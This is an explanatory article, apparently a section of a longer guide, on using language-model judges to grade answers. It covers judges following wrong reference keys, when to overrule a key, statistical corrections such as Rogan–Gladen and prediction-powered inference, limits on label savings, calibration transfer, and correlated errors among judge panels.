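When the reference was wrong, GPT-5 nearly always followed it, while Qwen often passed the correct answer instead. GPT-4o failed most correct answers and most answers that matched the reference, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. A developer who saw only GPT-4o's verdicts would conclude that the candidate was bad and see no sign that the reference was wrong.

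Judges were less likely to follow a false reference when it named someone famous or concerned a long-settled fact. They were more likely to accept one about something that changes often, presumably because they were less confident in the old answer. Larger models didn't consistently follow false references more than smaller ones did.

Firmer instructions helped only partly. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy was 48.7 points lower with random false references than with the original ones. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced this gap to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason first widened it to 66.2. In one such case, the reference gave Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* as Bing Russell, but the judge reasoned that the answer should be Shere Khan and failed a candidate that had matched the reference. With more plausible false references, reasoning reduced the gap slightly, from 22.0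 to 17.8 points.

### Obey or overrule

A judge that always follows the reference answers will repeat all of their errors. But if it overrules a reference whenever the two disagree, it is effectively grading without one, and it will reject correct references on the questions it can't solve, where they help most.

The better policy depends on whether the judge or the key is more reliable. Suppose the key is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, and the judge's errors are unrelated to the key's.

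| Share of questions the judge can solve | Judge right, key wrong | Key right, judge wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 665 | 35 |
| 80% | 40 | 190 | 10 |
| 98% | 49 | 19 | 1 |

If an answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a judge that can solve 80% of the questions would correct 40 errors by overruling the key, but would introduce 190 new ones. More generally, if the judge solves a share s of the questions and the key is right on a share k, overruling helps only when s(1 − k) > (1 − s)k, which simplifies to s > k. GPT-5.2 solved 43% of the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam. By this calculation, a judge with that success rate should always follow the key unless more than 57% of the key's answers are wrong.

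High confidence isn't enough reason for an LLM judge to overrule the answer key, because these judges are often confident and wrong, as GPT-5.4 was about made-up claims. Agreement between the judge and the candidate isn't enough either, since they may share a misconception.

A judge has much better grounds for overruling a reference when it can give a reason anyone can check, such as a short calculation showing that the MT-Bench answer about the triangle is wrong. When no such check exists, the judge can report the conflict and let a person decide. In the example above, a judge that can solve 98% of the questions would refer at most 69 of them to a person, including nearly all of the 50 errors in the key. A judge that can solve 30% would refer up to 715, which would save the person very little work.

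Test developers already find errors in a similar way. The mathematicians who wrote the questions for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) sometimes corrected their own answers after reading the models' replies, and in other cases found the mistake when they had to write out a full solution. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test about long documents, looked for errors among questions where one system's confident answer had been marked wrong.

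That search was efficient, but it couldn't show how many errors remained in the rest of the key. The researchers also left about 95 disputed answers unchanged because they couldn't prove the key was wrong. A person reviewing a conflict flagged by a judge may be no better able to settle it.

### Correct answers the key does not list

A reference can be correct and still cause a wrong verdict if the question has other correct answers. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), one question read "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference answered the question of who played the girl in the 2003 film, but the candidate answered about the characters, explaining that they have no names. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ignored the reference and passed the answer.

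The researchers counted this as the judge's only error in 30 verdicts, but conceded that the candidate's reading was the more obvious one. A judge that followed the answer key would have failed a reasonable answer.

When the reference for a short-answer question omits correct answers, the usual remedy is to list more accepted answers. In *IslamicTurathBench*, experts changed the accepted answers or the number required for full marks on 58 questions. A longer list works when someone can anticipate most of the correct answers, such as the different names for a person or a book.

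Some tasks, such as writing a summary or legal memo, have too many good answers to list. Kumar and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that even when many answers are acceptable, a reference can help a judge choose between two responses by showing what a good one looks like. Using several references helped only slightly in their experiments, where average accuracy on four datasets rose from 78.2% to 78.9% when the judges voted using references from different frontier models.

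## Reference answers for only a sample of the items

A developer who can't afford a verified reference answer for each of 10,000 outputs may still be able to pay experts to check a few hundred. Exam boards use a small sample of this kind, the seed items, to monitor their markers. A developer can also use the sample to correct the judge's score for the whole set. Researchers call an expert's verdict on a sampled answer a label.

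### Correcting the judge's average

The oldest correction comes from medicine, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in 1978 how to estimate the share of people who have a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test. Their method uses the test's sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease whom it detects, and its specificity, which is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. For a judge, sensitivity is the share of right answers it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails.

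*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the formula for a judge's reported score, which in these terms is:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The lenient judge in the first example had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and it reported a score of 56.5%. The formula gives (0.565 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.165 / 0.55 = 0.30, which is the true score of 30%.

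The correction applies only to the average, so the developer now knows roughly how many wrong answers passed but not which ones. That may be enough for comparing two models, but not for deciding whether to send a particular answer to a client.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the labels. Suppose the lenient judge grades 10,000 answers, and experts label another 200 answers from the same candidate, of which 60 are right and 140 are wrong. If the judge fails 84 of the 140 wrong answers, the estimated specificity is 0.60 and the corrected score is 30%. If it happens to fail 91, the estimate is 0.65 and the corrected score rises to 36%. If it fails 77, the corrected score falls to 23%.

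Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the total uncertainty:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the reported rate, n is the number of answers the judge graded, and θ is the corrected rate. Sensitivity is q₁, estimated from m₁ right answers, and specificity is q₀, estimated from m₀ wrong ones. In the example, the 95% interval is 30% plus or minus 11 points. If the developer knew sensitivity and specificity exactly, the margin would be only about 2 points.

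Using the 200 labels without the judge would give a more precise estimate, because the share of right answers among them estimates the candidate's score to within 6.4 points. The strict judge from the first example, with both rates at 0.95, is worth using because its corrected score has a margin of 3.5 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out how good a judge has to be before the correction beats the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can grade unlimited answers, both must be at least 85%, even in the most favorable case, where half the answers are right. For a candidate that is right 95% of the time, both must be at least about 96%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on another test, AlpacaEval.

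The correction still worked as intended on Chatbot Arena. When GPT-4.1-mini judged six older models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

Most problems with the Rogan–Gladen formula come from its denominator, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When the denominator is close to zero, the judge passes right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, and dividing by it magnifies every error. Very small samples also cause problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended titles were really in a catalog. For the film dataset MovieLens, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

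### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same materials differently. It starts with the judge's average score and adds the average amount by which the labels differ from the judge's verdicts:

estimate = average verdict on the unlabeled answers + average of (label − verdict) on the labeled answers

Suppose the lenient judge again passes 56.5% of 10,000 answers. Experts label 200 more, chosen at random, and find that 66 are right, or 33%. The judge passes 117 of these 200, or 58.5%, which is 25.5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 56.5 − 25.5 = 31%. This is lower than the 33% from the labels alone because the judge passed slightly more of the labeled answers than of the others, which suggests that the labeled sample was a little better than average.

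The variance has two parts:

variance = Var(verdict)/N + Var(label − verdict)/n

N is the number of unlabeled answers and n is the number of labeled ones. Judge verdicts are easy to collect, so a developer can make the first part tiny by using many of them. The second part is small only if the judge usually agrees with the experts. With a poor judge, the gaps can vary more than the labels themselves, which makes the estimate worse than one from the labels alone.

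A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. The table compares the methods for a candidate that is right 30% of the time, with 10,000 verdicts and 200 labels.

| Method | Margin of error, lenient judge | Margin of error, strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.6 points | 3.2 points |
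| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 5.5 points | 3.1 points |

With the tuned method, the lenient judge makes 200 labels as informative as about 270, and the strict judge makes them as informative as about 860.

Rogan–Gladen is less precise here because it does not use the share of labeled answers that were right. That becomes an advantage if the labeled sample has a different mix of right and wrong answers than the full set. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, half of the candidate's answers were right, while the share in the labeled set ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed accurate on average, but prediction-powered inference did not.

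Prediction-powered inference needs labels for a random sample of the answers being evaluated. A developer who labels only suspicious answers, or chooses the next comparison based on earlier results, can't use the ordinary formula. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results influence which pairs are compared.

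### When the judge is no better than the candidate

These methods save the most labels when the judge is much more accurate than the candidate, as the strict judge is in the example. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the candidate, no correction of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

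The proof covers right-or-wrong scores and labels from a random sample. It assumes that the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate is right. The correction also has to be unbiased, meaning correct on average, and can't use details of the individual questions to predict where the judge will err. Under these conditions, Dorner and colleagues showed that tuned prediction-powered inference is the best possible method, and that it multiplies the value of each label by at most:

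1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. If the judge agrees with the labels no more often than the candidate answers correctly, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the multiplier is at most 2.

An example shows why the correlation can't be higher. Suppose a candidate gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. A judge agrees with the experts on 90% of them and makes its mistakes in the most helpful way, by failing all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. Half of the answers it fails are therefore right. ρ² is 0.44, so 100 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about as much precision as 180 labels alone. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with the experts 90% of the time, but its verdicts would save no labels.

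The savings are smaller still if the candidate correctly answers every question the judge does, and more. When the judge grades answers to yes/no questions by comparing them with its own, the multiplier is at most 1.125. The uncorrected scores can also reverse the models' ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A candidate that gets those 80 and another 5 right will match the judge on 95 questions, because they give the same wrong answer to the other 15. A better candidate that gets 90 right will match on only 90, and a perfect one on 80.

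The measured savings were mostly below the theoretical limit. On MMLU, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and it was often far below 2. On MT-Bench, it was always below 2. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass/fail verdicts raised the multiplier, but not above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dorner and colleagues also report that the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% in earlier research.

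These judges date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones can have the same problem on questions of preference. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons between chatbot responses. If each side wins half the time and the judge errs equally often on both, adding the judge's answers makes 100 human labels worth roughly 116.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using the judge's scores just to organize the human sample, which is simpler, and adding further corrections only if they are worthwhile.

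The limit on the multiplier is higher when the judge is better than the candidate. The multiplier can be as high as 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, and as high as 20 if it makes a tenth as many. A judge could be better than a frontier candidate if checking is much easier than answering, or if the judge has material that the candidate lacked.

Without such an advantage, the limit applies to a developer's newest model. Suppose experts need an hour per answer, and the developer needs 400 labels to get the precision it wants. A judge no more accurate than the new model can save at most 200 of those 400 hours, however many verdicts it gives.

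But the limit applies only to estimating the average. A judge that saves few labels may still be good at finding errors. In the example with 1,000 answers, experts who read only the 200 the judge failed would find all 100 mistakes. Before relying on the judge this way, they would need evidence that it rarely passes wrong answers. If they checked 300 randomly chosen passed answers and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed answers were wrong.

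### Reusing a correction

Developers would need fewer labels if they could measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every new model. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this only if the rates stay the same, and in the solar cell experiment they did not. Claude Opus 5.5 without a reference had an overall sensitivity of 0.693 and specificity of 0.889, and it gave the database system a score of 66.4%. Correcting that score with the overall rates gives 95%, but the true score was 52.6%. The correction makes the estimate much worse because Opus passed far more of this system's wrong answers than of the others'.

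Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on a labeled set also apply to items outside it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. The labeled set contained no pairs of human reviewers, so applying the same error rates to them was plausible but untested, as the paper acknowledges.

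*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can badly distort a comparison. Mistral Large judged the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was in fact slightly better.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
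| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction ranked Qwen above Gemma with high confidence, although Gemma was better. The judge graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, for which its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09. Even the best method overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. On mathematics questions, the judge did better and the models were almost tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

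Whether a judge overrates or underrates a candidate can also depend on how strong the candidate is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves and sometimes greatly overrated models from their own provider. It recommends measuring the error rates separately for each pair of judge and candidate.

A change of domain can cause similar trouble. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested a different kind of correction, which adjusts a judge's stated probability that an answer is right. If a judge gives 90% to answers that are right 70% of the time, the correction should lower the 90% to 70%. They fitted corrections in one domain and applied them in another, using eight domains that included mathematics, coding and summarization. The tests covered 13 judges and 1,176 transfers.

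The main experiment used eight small judges and two common methods of correcting their probabilities. Temperature scaling adjusts how extreme the probabilities are, and Platt scaling can also shift them all up or down. The table shows how often the corrected probabilities were less accurate than the originals.

| Method | Fitted in another domain | Fitted with 16 labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
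| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new domain clearly helped Platt scaling. Temperature scaling transferred fairly well without them, perhaps because it has less freedom to fit peculiarities of the old domain. The difference between its two figures is well within the margin of error. For four somewhat larger judges, Platt scaling fitted on another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. Each domain had only 40 questions, and the candidates were very small models, so these rates may not apply to frontier systems.

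Afrin and Shihab also tested whether a developer could use the difference in the candidate's accuracy between the two domains to predict which transfers would fail. That difference correlated only weakly with the harm done by Platt scaling, at 0.25, and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers.

They prove that no method can guarantee a good correction without labels from the new domain or some assumption about it. Suppose a judge gives the same score to a set of answers in each of two new domains, and 25% of those answers are right in one domain but 75% in the other. Without labels, the two domains can look identical, so any method will produce the same probability for both and be at least 25 percentage points off in one.

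### Inferring accuracy from agreement

A developer with no labels can only compare the judges' verdicts with each other. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for estimating accuracy from these comparisons. The method first treats the majority verdict on each answer as provisionally correct and estimates each judge's error rates from that. It then calculates the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to judges who seem more accurate. It uses those probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

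A simplified case with three judges shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half the answers are right, each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and the judges' errors are independent. Let a and b be the accuracies of judges A and B. Then:

2 × (share of verdicts on which A and B agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. If A agrees with B on 66% of answers and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 58%, the left-hand sides are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for B and C. The method assumes that the judges are better than chance, because three judges who were wrong as often as these are right would agree at the same rates.

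The calculation fails if B and C share mistakes. Suppose each is still right 70% of the time, but they agree on 96% of answers.

| Judge | True accuracy | Inferred if B and C agree on 58% | Inferred if B and C agree on 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 67% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 98% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 98% |

The method now rates the two similar judges as nearly perfect and the best judge as the worst. It takes the similar judges' agreement as evidence of accuracy because it assumes that independent judges would rarely make the same mistake.

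LLM judges often do make the same mistakes, as the frontier judges on paired responses showed. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

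effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

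Dawid–Skene and voting weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and independent panels, even with access to the correct answers. People disagreed on many of the questions, which partly explains the low accuracy, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty accounted for little of the gap. *AGORA* (2026) describes a newer method that needs several times fewer items than Dawid–Skene to reach the same accuracy. This method also uses only the judges' scores, and the paper acknowledges that it inherits any bias all the judges share.

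Shared mistakes also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues estimated that ten small judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two sets of responses, a test that treated every vote as independent found a statistically significant difference, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not. They recommend using a small labeled set to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes.

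### Screening judges without expert labels

In October 2026, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* described a more modest use of agreement, to narrow down the candidate judges before any expert gets involved. The researchers were developing an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They trained two small models on different amounts of data and collected 1,200 responses to practice scenarios. Three judges that could run on local computers and two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored every response on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety.

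To screen the local judges, the researchers looked for missing or unusable scores and compared each local judge's agreement with the commercial judges to the commercial judges' agreement with each other. They then tested whether judges favored models from their own family, and whether the choice between the two coaching models depended on the judge. Two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, were statistically indistinguishable from the commercial standard on six of the seven qualities. The researchers dropped the third, Granite-4.2-30B, which matched the standard on only one.

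That standard was not very demanding, since the commercial judges' own scores had correlations of only 0.34 to 0.58. They also differed in strictness. Claude gave the same coaching model an average correctness score of 0.88, while GPT gave it 0.73. A local judge could match their scores closely and still predict a dental hygienist's judgment poorly.

The screening was better at exposing obvious faults. Thirty-five responses reached the length limit, nearly all of them after drifting into repeated or unrelated text. Four judges gave these much lower scores for relevance. Granite-4.2-30B gave them 0.98 on average, almost the same as the 0.99 it gave complete responses, which is clearly wrong even to someone without dental expertise.

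It couldn't settle a less obvious disagreement about invented claims. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39% of one coaching model's responses for these, while the other four judges flagged 4.5% to 20%. Across both coaching models, GPT alone flagged 39 responses. It may have been oversensitive or noticed errors that the others missed. The researchers plan to include these responses in a later expert review, and labels for just those 39 could show which explanation is right.
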